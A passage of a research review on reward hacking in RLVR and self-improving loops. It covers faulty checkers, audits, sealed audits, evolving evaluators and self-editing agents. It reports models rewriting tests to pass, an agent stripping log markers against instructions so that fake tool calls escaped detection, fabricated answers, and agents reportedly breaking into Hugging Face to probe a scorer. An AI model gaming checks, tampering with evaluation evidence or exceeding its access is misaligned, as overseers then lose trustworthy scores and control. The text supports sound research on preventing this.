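The error share grows exactly when the two terms in the square brackets add up to more than zero. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a larger share reinforces errors more strongly.

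### A question with three answers

As an illustration, take a single question with one correct answer, one wrong answer that the checker accepts and one wrong answer that it rejects. In the softmax model described earlier, where each answer has its own score, the leakage term is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the formula reduces to

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The error share grows if the accepted error is more likely than the correct answer, and shrinks if it is less likely.

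| | Correct answer | Accepted error | Acceptance p | Error share q | Growth rate of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model can often answer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 9% | −0.14 |
| Question the model can hardly answer | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 95% | +0.019 |

The accepted error is equally common in both rows, and only the model's ability differs. In the first row, the error becomes more common for a while because it takes probability from the rejected answer, but the correct answer grows about twice as fast. In the second row, growth is slow at first because the checker accepts so few answers. Given enough training, whichever accepted answer was more common at the start ends up with nearly all the probability, so the second model would finish with acceptance near 100% and accuracy near zero.

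Training therefore reinforces wrongly accepted answers most on tasks the model cannot yet solve. Such tasks are common in training, where Agrawal and colleagues found many problems on which no sampled answer was correct. An exact checker gives no reward on those problems, but a slightly faulty one rewards some answers, all of them wrong. Moving to harder tasks, the usual remedy for a plateau, can thus corrupt training if the checker is not exact.

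### When answers share parameters

In a real model, answers share parameters, so rewarding one changes the scores of many others, and the leakage term can take any value.

Suppose training can adjust only how short a model's programs are. On a scale where higher means shorter, rejected programs average 0, correct programs 1, and wrong programs that pass the tests 1.2, because they skip some cases. The leakage term is (1.2 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 0.2 and the hack bias is 0.04q. Their sum is positive for any q, so even an error that makes up a millionth of accepted answers will become more common relative to correct programs. This happens because rewarding correct programs teaches the model to write shorter programs, which favours the wrong ones that pass, since they are shorter than the correct ones.

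Now suppose training adjusts how carefully programs handle unusual inputs, and this care averages 0 for rejected programs, 0.8 for accepted errors and 1 for correct programs. The leakage term becomes −0.2, and the hack bias cannot exceed 0.04. The error share falls even if it starts at 99%, because learning to be careful makes correct programs more likely relative to accepted errors.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated choice problem in which the options share features. When 50% of the accepted choices were errors at the start, accuracy fell throughout. When 10% were errors, accuracy and acceptance rose together. When 30% were errors, they should have faded according to the three-answer formula. But accuracy rose for a time and then fell, so checks made only early in the run would have missed the decline.

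### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect such a turn from the training record alone, even though the record contains every question, answer, verdict and update.

Suppose two people train identical models on the same sorting tests, with the same random choices. One wants programs that pass those tests, and the other wants programs that sort every list. Some accepted programs fail on untested lists, which is an error only for the second person. The two training records are identical however long they run, so any program that monitors them will either raise a false alarm for the first person or miss the second person's errors.

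A similar argument applies to corrections. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, but only one is correct. A good correction makes the incorrect kind less likely without making the correct kind less likely. A controller that receives only the verdicts makes the same update whichever kind is correct, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible goal, but some monitors may still work in practice. For example, someone who knows what sorting means can read a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 and see that it is wrong, though that knowledge doesn't come from the checker's verdicts.

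The common practice of penalising a model for moving away from its starting point has the same limitation. The penalty restricts how far the error rate can move, but not whether it rises or falls. For instance, if the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.02, the probability of an accepted error has changed by at most 10 percentage points. If the starting model already made many of these errors, staying close to it preserves them.

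### Correcting the loop with audits

The missing information can come from audits, in which a person or a more reliable program checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust the direction of training. They calculate which parameter changes would make the errors found by the audits less likely, then remove the part of those changes that would affect how fast acceptance rises. The remaining part moves probability from accepted errors to correct answers.

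The method reduces the error share only if its correction is stronger than the combined pressure from leakage and hack bias. If that pressure stays below a fixed level, doubling the correction's strength halves the upper bound on the long-run error share. The proof assumes that the audits cover every error the model produces, though partial coverage can work if the correction still points in roughly the right direction.

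To test this, they trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had the correct last two digits but errors in the earlier ones, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on examples that included equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the checker accepted, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

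| Training | Result on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 99.4% accepted, 2.2% correct |
| Checker and audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% correct |
| Checker and audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% correct |

This is a large effect, averaged over five runs. But the task made cheating easy, and an exact program could do the audits with very little computation. In a loop that accepts a million answers, auditing a quarter of them means 250,000 audits. Corrections based on smaller samples can be right on average, but the estimates are noisier, so an individual correction may make things worse.

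### Random errors and repeatable errors

The analysis assumes that the checker accepts the same wrong answers every time. Some checkers err at random instead, which harms training much less. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, regardless of their content. The average reward is then 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The gap of 0.7 is smaller than the 1.0 an exact checker would give, but it still favours correct answers. No wrong answer earns more on average than any other, so the model has no shortcut to learn.

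*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even when experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.9%. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

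Repeatable errors can be far more destructive. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi describe experiments on simple arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty checkers. They report that accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", against 85.6% with an accurate checker. When it rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A fault that rewarded the shortcut only half the time did no such damage, because the shortcut then brought too little reward compared with honest attempts. The damage depended on how much extra reward the shortcut brought and how often the model already used it, which an overall error rate does not capture.

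### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Those faults were artificial, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the faults in a test suite that people actually train on. The suite comes from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds roughly a hundred more tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems, using the original tests to reward one and the extra tests alone to reward the other. Zhang ran each setup five times, for 400 steps per run, and fixed the main analysis plan beforehand.

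The copy trained on the original tests scored 8.37 points higher on its own training reward, but 0.20 points lower on 292 other problems that Zhang graded with the extra tests. Statistically, a difference of more than about 0.75 points on those problems was unlikely.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 48% of them to be wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so all the positive reinforcement went to suspect programs. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. The result was similar with two other small models, and there was no detectable growth in runs of 800 steps either, though for one of the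 models a modest rise could easily have been missed.

The variety of the errors may be part of the reason. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. In the softmax model, each answer's score rises in proportion to its own probability. If a correct program has a probability of 1% and ten wrong programs have 0.2% each, the correct program's probability grows relative to theirs, even though the wrong programs together are twice as common. Correct programs also vary, so this can only partly explain the result. Zhang found that the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and concluded that the weak tests had failed to remove old errors but had not introduced new ones.

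The experiment also applied little optimisation pressure. Both copies improved by less than 3 points on the held-out MBPP problems, so the result does not show what would happen in a much longer run with a stronger model. It does suggest that weak tests can be found and repaired before training. Zhang first sampled 16 programs per problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which problems would give the most false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the false rewards.

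### Gains from random rewards

A model's accuracy can rise even when its rewards contain no information about correctness, which complicates any claim that training tolerated a bad checker. "Spurious Rewards" (Shao et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks with rewards that were random, depended only on the format of the answer, or favoured wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from random rewards at 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 from accurate ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little.

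Later papers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training makes Qwen models retrieve memorised answers to benchmark questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect to clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. With clipping, random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's answers are, and the model learns nothing from the rewards themselves.

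*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) favours the more general explanation that random updates sometimes strengthen an ability the model already has. One experiment replaced the questions with strings of random tokens, kept an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem, and set the rewards by coin toss. One OLMo-2 checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%.

A flawed checker may therefore contribute little to a run that improves a model by 20 points. Comparing the run with one that uses random rewards would show how much the checker contributed. The study that reversed rewards came close to this comparison when it reversed half of them, which left no information about correctness, and the models stopped learning. So at least in that setup, the improvement with 40% of rewards reversed depended on the remaining signal.

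### Optimistic and pessimistic checkers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares several kinds of checker error on a task whose true score can be computed exactly. In the task, a set of rules allows or blocks requests from a software agent, based on ten properties of each request, such as the tool and the target domain. The model must explain a decision by citing the properties that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of properties that fixes a decision. The true score is high when the model cites all the properties in one such set and few irrelevant ones.

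They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Checker used as the reward | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, except that one rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads each property 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each property 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
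| Looks only at the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Rewards citing enough properties to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards citing the properties that matter, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |

The last two checkers are optimistic, in that they score explanations above their true value on average. Neither penalises irrelevant properties, and the model learned to cite seven or eight where three might be enough. In the run that ended at 0.667, the checker's own score was 0.940, so its score rose while true performance fell, much as in the reward-model experiments of 2022. The checker that looked only at decisions soon gave every answer full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. The checker with a missing rule gave many wrong scores but still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and did no clear harm.

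Ranking errors in optimistic checkers, which score too high, did about 2.3 times as much damage as equally frequent errors in pessimistic checkers, which score too low. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that an optimistic checker gives the model something worthless to aim for, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good attempts. When they repeated the comparison with different software and settings, the ratio was 3.2, but with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The damage was much smaller in the repeat, between 0.017 and 0.096 for the "enough properties" checker compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain why.

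Other evidence is mixed on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of code generation in which false acceptances did more harm than equally informative false rejections, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics that found the opposite. Both studies used random errors, which a model cannot learn to exploit, so they do not contradict the finding about padded explanations.

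### Rare cheating that took over

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which cheating can start out very rare. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, for example by turning 3, 5 and 2 into 16 with (3 + 5) × 2. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it can either solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to always pass. Training rewards a passing test, while a separate program that the model cannot edit records whether it solved the original puzzle.

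With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the loophole was open to them throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, a common step before reinforcement learning, on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these contained cheating, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several learned to exploit the loophole within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all after the same training.

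In smaller training sets of 2,000 examples, the team varied the share that showed cheating from 5% to 20%. Three smaller models all learned to cheat, but they started later when the share was lower. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, had mostly not learned to cheat from the original mixture, but here it reached a cheating rate of about 80% whatever the share.

The three-answer formula cannot explain how such a rare error became dominant, but shared parameters probably can. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, whereas a correct expression solves only one. When the model cannot solve a puzzle, only cheating earns a reward, and that reward also makes cheating more likely on puzzles it can solve. Khalifa and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they found that some models gave up correct solutions as cheating spread.

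The contamination got through a filter that many self-improving loops use, which keeps whatever passes the check as training data. A loop that fine-tunes a model on its own accepted answers could introduce the same contamination without using another company's model.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested a remedy on the same task. It rewarded the model both for the test result and for resembling human demonstrations, as judged by a second network trained to recognise them. Training on the test result alone quickly led to cheating. With the added reward, the model cheated very little and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the true score, even though 10% of the demonstrations showed cheating. Like the audits, the demonstrations provided information about the goal that was missing from the checker's verdicts.

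## Loops that change their own tasks, tests or code

In ordinary training, people choose the tasks, write the checker and decide which parts of the system may change. A self-improving loop can take over some of this work, and the more it controls, the more ways its actions can make its score misleading. A model that sets its own exercises can raise its pass rate by setting easier ones. An agent that edits its own code may edit the part that writes the records a checker reads.

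### Fixed tasks and a fixed checker

A loop that controls only its answers cannot corrupt an exact checker, but it can still stop improving or come to solve a narrower range of problems. Researchers measure both effects with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a Pass@1 of 1% but a Pass@256 of 92%.

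Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to zero. Average Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but average Pass@256 falls from 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) reported this pattern in real models. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), which summarises that result, RLVR in many cases improved Pass@k only for small k, and for large k the trained models often did worse than their base models. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a growing body of research that also concludes that RLVR strengthens a model's existing skills without adding new ones.

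Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured both a plateau and narrowing in the same run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while Pass@1 on separate problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 epochs, and Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

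Chen and colleagues still reject the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing new. If one answer in eight is correct, the model's chance of solving the problem on one attempt is probably near 1/8, and Pass@256 is already so close to 1 that more training cannot raise it. Most updates in a standard run go to problems like this, where they can only make the model's answers more alike. Average Pass@256 could therefore fall even while the model learned to solve some new problems.

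In the study, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Training only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised Pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such training has no correct answers to reinforce, so it can only push the model away from wrong ones.

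Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of p. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% occasionally produces a correct answer in eight attempts, yet its Pass@256 is only 23%, so training on it could still expand what the model can solve. Pass@256 is also a poor measure of skill when the checker compares only final answers. A model that guesses the right number 1% of the time has the same Pass@256, 92%, as one that finds a valid argument 1% of the time. Some of the problems that a model seems to lose or gain in training may therefore be ones it only ever guessed.

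Other work suggests that the outcome depends on the starting model and the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites the ProRL experiments, in which prolonged training kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks, but the gains levelled off on others. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that RLVR mainly sharpens a model on tasks it can already do, but may unlock new behaviour on tasks just at the edge of its ability.

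A fixed checker does not seem to make narrowing unavoidable. Chen and colleagues also tried a method that estimates how much each problem can still expand what the model can solve, and shifts training towards the problems that can expand it most. It improved average Pass@k across a wide range of k, with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward.

### Tasks the loop sets for itself

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of tasks. One remedy is to let the model write new tasks and have an outside program check the answers. Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025) does this with short Python programs. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the true output. The same model then has to work out a missing piece, such as the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. Python checks the answer.

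A model that sets its own tasks could choose trivial ones, so Absolute Zero rewards the task-setting role for difficulty. If a share s of the attempts at a task succeed, the task earns a reward of 1 − s, but it earns nothing if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task the model always solves earns 0, and one it solves once earns 0.875. As the model improves, its old tasks stop earning rewards and it has to find harder ones.

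Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model without human-written tasks, then tested it on coding benchmarks it had not helped write. Its average score rose by about five points.

Provers can invent their own theorems in a similar way. In Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, also from 2025, one role proposes conjectures, another tries to prove them, and Lean checks the proofs. Training favours conjectures that the prover can only just prove. The system proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formalised problems, compared with 13.2% for repeated training on a fixed list of statements. The new conjectures seem to have helped the prover get past a plateau.

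Both methods reward difficulty, which is a proxy for usefulness. A program that scrambles a string 50 times is hard to trace by hand but teaches the model very little. If the loop drifted towards puzzles like that, the checker would still grade every answer correctly, and only outside benchmarks would show that the model had stopped learning useful skills.

The difficulty reward would also work badly with a faulty checker. Suppose the model cannot solve a task, but a bug lets one in eight of its wrong answers pass. The task earns 0.875, the same as a hard task that the model correctly solves one time in eight. The task-setting role would learn to produce tasks that trigger the bug, even if the model never looked for bugs when answering. Training would also reinforce accepted errors most strongly on these tasks.

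### Sealed audits

When a loop changes its own tasks, its pass rate no longer shows whether it is improving. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose measuring progress on a sealed audit, a fixed set of examples that the system cannot choose, change or inspect. If E(θ) is the average error of model θ on the audit, the reward for each update is the drop in error:

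r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

Suppose the error goes from 10 to 7, up to 8, then down to 6. The rewards are 3, −1 and 2, which add up to 4, the total improvement from 10 to 6. The intermediate values always cancel, so the total reward for a sequence of updates can't exceed the overall improvement.

If the loop ignored setbacks instead of subtracting them, the same run would earn 5. A model whose error alternated between 7 and 8 would then earn 1 every second update without ever improving.

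The audit also has to stay independent of the tasks the system chooses. Mittal and Gupta trained models on grid puzzles and measured progress both on data from the model's own training stream and on the audit. The training-stream measurement overstated progress on the audit by a factor of roughly 40.

A real audit has a limited number of examples, so its score is only an estimate. For an error rate between 0 and 1, an audit of n examples and N models that the loop could possibly reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most

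2√(ln(2N/0.05) / 2n)

with 95% probability. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 possible models, the limit is 4.6 percentage points. With a million possible models, it is only 5.9 points. The number of updates does not appear in the formula, so a longer run cannot build up a larger overstatement.

The limit on overstatement may be too high to be useful for a large neural network, because N, the number of forms the network can take, is so large. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a 24-example audit, its apparent improvement was 2.39 while its true performance got worse by 1.50. An attacker who never saw the examples but could request scores repeatedly also overfit the audit in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or drawing a fresh sample for each score kept the overstatement within the expected limit.

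The guarantee covers performance on the audit, which is still a measure of the goal and not the goal itself. If the audit consists of unit tests with gaps, higher scores on a sealed copy show only that the loop really got better at passing such tests.

### An evaluator that improves with the agent

A sealed audit keeps the measure fixed, which can also stop a loop from improving. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator improves along with the agents it scores. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, but some of its agents are evaluators, such as code reviewers or proof graders.

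Changing the evaluator freely would make scores from different times impossible to compare. The system therefore changes it only in this way:

1. The run consists of separate periods. During each one, a single frozen evaluator scores all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
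3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a better cautious estimate on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and re-scores old agents when it needs them.

The cautious estimate is the low end of the plausible range for an evaluator's accuracy. It is about 0.64 for a rival evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples and about 0.78 for one that is right on 85 of 100, so a rival rarely wins through luck on a few examples.

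Iacob and colleagues report that erasing the scores mattered, since a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents in a control run that kept them. To limit re-scoring, they let the gaps between evaluator replacements grow. If the gaps double each time, a run of 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 re-scorings, compared with about 500,000 if everything were re-scored after each evaluation.

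The comparison below is with a similar search whose evaluators never change. Each figure is for the best agent that the search found.

| Measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, held-out coding tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, held-out coding tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Written papers accepted, average of four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Written proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
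| Written proofs with full marks | 45.0% | 48.3% |

The coding results are the most convincing because ordinary tests measured them. Tests also remained part of the score during the search, and the evolving code reviewer only supplemented them. On DeepSWE, the two searches did about equally well at equal cost, but the fixed search then stopped finding better agents while the other continued to find them. The gain on Polyglot is small, though the search needed fewer tokens to reach it.

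Only other models judged the papers. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system itself, but the gain does not depend on it, since the averages without it are still 25.7% and 43.7%. A larger concern is that the reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers.

The evolving system showed no clear advantage on proofs, which the models wrote in ordinary mathematical language rather than Lean. A hand-designed prover got full marks on 55.0% of its proofs, compared with 48.3% for the best evolved prover. The evolved prover's average grade was higher (4.33 against 4.07), but the difference is well within the margin of error and disappears when the system's own grader is removed from the panel. With equal search compute, the evolved prover only matched the prover from the fixed-evaluator search, and it needed about four times as many tokens to pull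 ahead. The search counted a proof as a success only if the grader gave it full marks, but most of the improvement was in proofs that fell just short.

Evolving the evaluator repaired one known bias. The paper reviewer in the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and judged 80% of the anchor papers correctly, though the more lenient reviewer was more accurate. Similar acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers are about as good as the human-written ones, and no person judged whether they were.

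The anchor keeps the evaluator from drifting, but it also limits what the evaluator can learn. For example, if the known answers don't reward originality, a new evaluator gets no credit for recognising it. The anchor can also become less reliable, because every replacement reuses it and the search may find evaluators that suit those particular examples. Replacing the evaluator less often as the run goes on reduces this risk, and the team kept a separate set of examples for the final results.

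When a model is the only judge in a loop, nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes. Reddy M and Karmakar's small coding model did better when real test results corrected its learned reward than when an AI judge did. In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model revised its own answers for up to 20 rounds, and a monitor stopped a task if the answers drifted too far. The model broke none of the team's rules in code or mathematics, where many of the rules, such as valid syntax, were easy to check. On 63 questions about truthfulness, it broke the rules 170 times, more than half of them by making things up. This is weak evidence, partly because the paper gives the share of tasks that settled down as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

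### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent change its own tools and working methods. For example, its agents switched from a tool that overwrote whole files to one that changes a single passage, and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agents could not improve the editing. That version's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that having the improved agents make the edits helped.

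The gains carried over between benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. Both benchmarks use tests to judge code, so this comparison could have missed a weakness common to such tests.

Another run went wrong when Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system evolve an agent that did not fake tool calls. With very long inputs, the language model inside the agent sometimes wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text, along with invented results such as a list of passing tests. The agent's code put special markers in its log whenever a tool actually ran, so markers in the model's own text meant that it had imitated a tool call without making one. A function hidden from the agent checked for these imitations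 and gave a score of up to 2, averaged over three tasks.

Agent 114 reached a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy into its fake calls, so the function that checked for them detected nothing wrong, even though the model was still inventing results. Agent 96 had made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67, so a loop that selected by score alone would have chosen agent 114.

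The edit may have been an innocent attempt to tidy the log, since a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a structured format. The loop would have given the edit the same score whatever its purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking functions, so hiding them helped. But hiding the function could not protect the log it depended on, because the agent's own code wrote that log.

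### Rewrites that require a proof

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself based on proofs rather than test scores. While it does its ordinary work, part of it searches for a proof that some change to its code would raise its expected utility.

Such a machine would not accept a change that only removed markers from a log, because removing them doesn't prove that the program works better. But it would still only have to prove an improvement in utility as people had defined it. If utility were the number of tests passed, the machine could prove that storing the answers to those tests was an improvement, and then store them.

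Requiring proof also means that such a machine must miss some improvements. To prove that a new program is better than the old one, the machine may have to prove that the old one never produces the right answer, even if it runs forever. No proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

Moser and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that a procedure find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains any, rather than judge every proposed change correctly. They prove that even this is impossible for programs in general, including when the procedure can read the code that generates the proposals. As in their result about gates, the proof uses a proposal that makes the procedure fail by running it on the proposal itself.

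Limits on time and on the number of proposals remove the problem. Suppose the procedure considers 100 proposals and runs each for up to a million steps. It can try them all, so it never misses a proposal that scores higher within that limit and never picks one that doesn't. The self-referential trick fails because the procedure itself takes more than a million steps, so a proposal that runs it cannot finish in time and scores zero.

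Real loops have such limits, so the impossibility proof is not a practical obstacle to building them. But the guarantee covers only the score within the limit. In Moser and colleagues' earlier example, the program got faster but solved fewer tasks, and every revision would still satisfy the guarantee.

### What has to stay outside the loop

The agent must not be able to change the program that gives the verdict or the file that stores the scores. The markers case shows that it must not be able to change the evidence behind the verdict either. If a separate process had recorded which tools really ran, agent 114 could not have improved its score by changing its own log.

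When the evaluator can change, the anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators have to stay fixed. The search process that decides which agents to keep probably has to stay fixed too. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they suggest letting future agents edit it. An agent that could edit it might favour its own descendants regardless of their scores. Zhang and colleagues also suggest including a part that the system cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest.

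Keeping these parts separate gets harder as agents become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

A checker that stays completely outside the loop stops the system from changing what the score means, but it does not detect a narrowing range of solutions, useless self-set tasks or correct solutions that fail because they now exceed the time limit. People can detect these problems by occasionally using a measure the loop does not optimise, such as success over 256 attempts, a sealed audit or the same tests with a longer time limit. Human reviewers' opinions would be the obvious measure for the papers that evolving reviewers helped to improve, but no human reviewers have seen those papers.

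## Whether gains carry over to open-ended work

An exact checker protects a self-improvement loop from Goodhart degradation only in the domain it checks. Developers often hope that training on proofs and programs will also make a model better at writing, advice and research. If they judge progress in those areas by the model's mathematics score, they are using the score as a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it however exact the checker is.

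Suppose a loop selects between two versions of a model. One solves 80% of the mathematics problems and writes a useful report 50% of the time. The other solves 75% and writes a useful report 60% of the time. A loop that selects on the mathematics score alone keeps the first, so anyone who wants reports gets the worse model, even though the checker scored every answer correctly. How much this matters depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the loop neither trained on nor scored.

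### Routes from checkable to uncheckable work

Gains would carry over most directly through habits of reasoning. A model that learns to split a proof into cases and recheck its steps might do the same when it reads a contract.

Gains can also carry over through software. A system that improves only at programming can still build simulators and data tools for other fields without gaining new skill in those fields. But people still have to find out whether the tools work there.

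Many open-ended tasks have checkable parts. A program can confirm that the sums in a report add up, though not that the advice is wise. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) goes further and turns tasks such as writing and summarising into a game. The environment secretly makes one player the spy, and the players try to identify the spy from what each has produced. Players earn more when fewer others suspect them, and also when they identify the spy. A simple rule can score the game because the environment assigned the spy. Winning is still a proxy for writing well, since a dull text may attract no suspicion.

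The remaining route is to improve the judges. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), for example, tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, because models optimised without a reliable reward tend to produce fluent but poor text.

### Practice and missing data

Reed doubts that these routes lead quickly to general ability. He thinks AI systems get good at what they practise, and cites their uneven skills as evidence. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says one engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed argues that this piecemeal work would be unnecessary if training generalised well.

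Reed also thinks that the data needed to practise most kinds of work do not exist. The internet is full of descriptions of work but has few records of people doing it. For instance, there is plenty of strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but a model trained on it learns to write plausible advice rather than to choose winning moves. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

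He argues that simulation cannot fill the gap because some of the data do not exist until a product is on sale. Buyers reveal what they want through what they buy, and a simulator cannot supply that information in advance. This argument is strongest for business and politics and weaker for engineering, where the laws of physics do not depend on people's preferences.

One reply is that future systems will need far fewer examples. Reed answers that past gains in efficiency seem to have come mostly from better data, and that even a huge gain is useless if there are no relevant examples. But if skills transfer even partly, practice on related tasks provides some relevant experience. By supposing there is none, Reed assumes much of what he or she is trying to show.

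Another reply is continual learning, in which a system leaves the laboratory with few skills and learns the rest on the job. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could identify the best learning method without testing it on a variety of real problems. They could test it on unfamiliar games and programming languages, but those give quick feedback, and many jobs do not. If a skill took 1,000 attempts of a week each, one system would need about 19 years to learn it. A thousand copies that pooled their experience could finish in a week, but only if no attempt depended on the result of an earlier one. Part of Reed's case also holds even if continual learning works, because the system still has to learn from real work.

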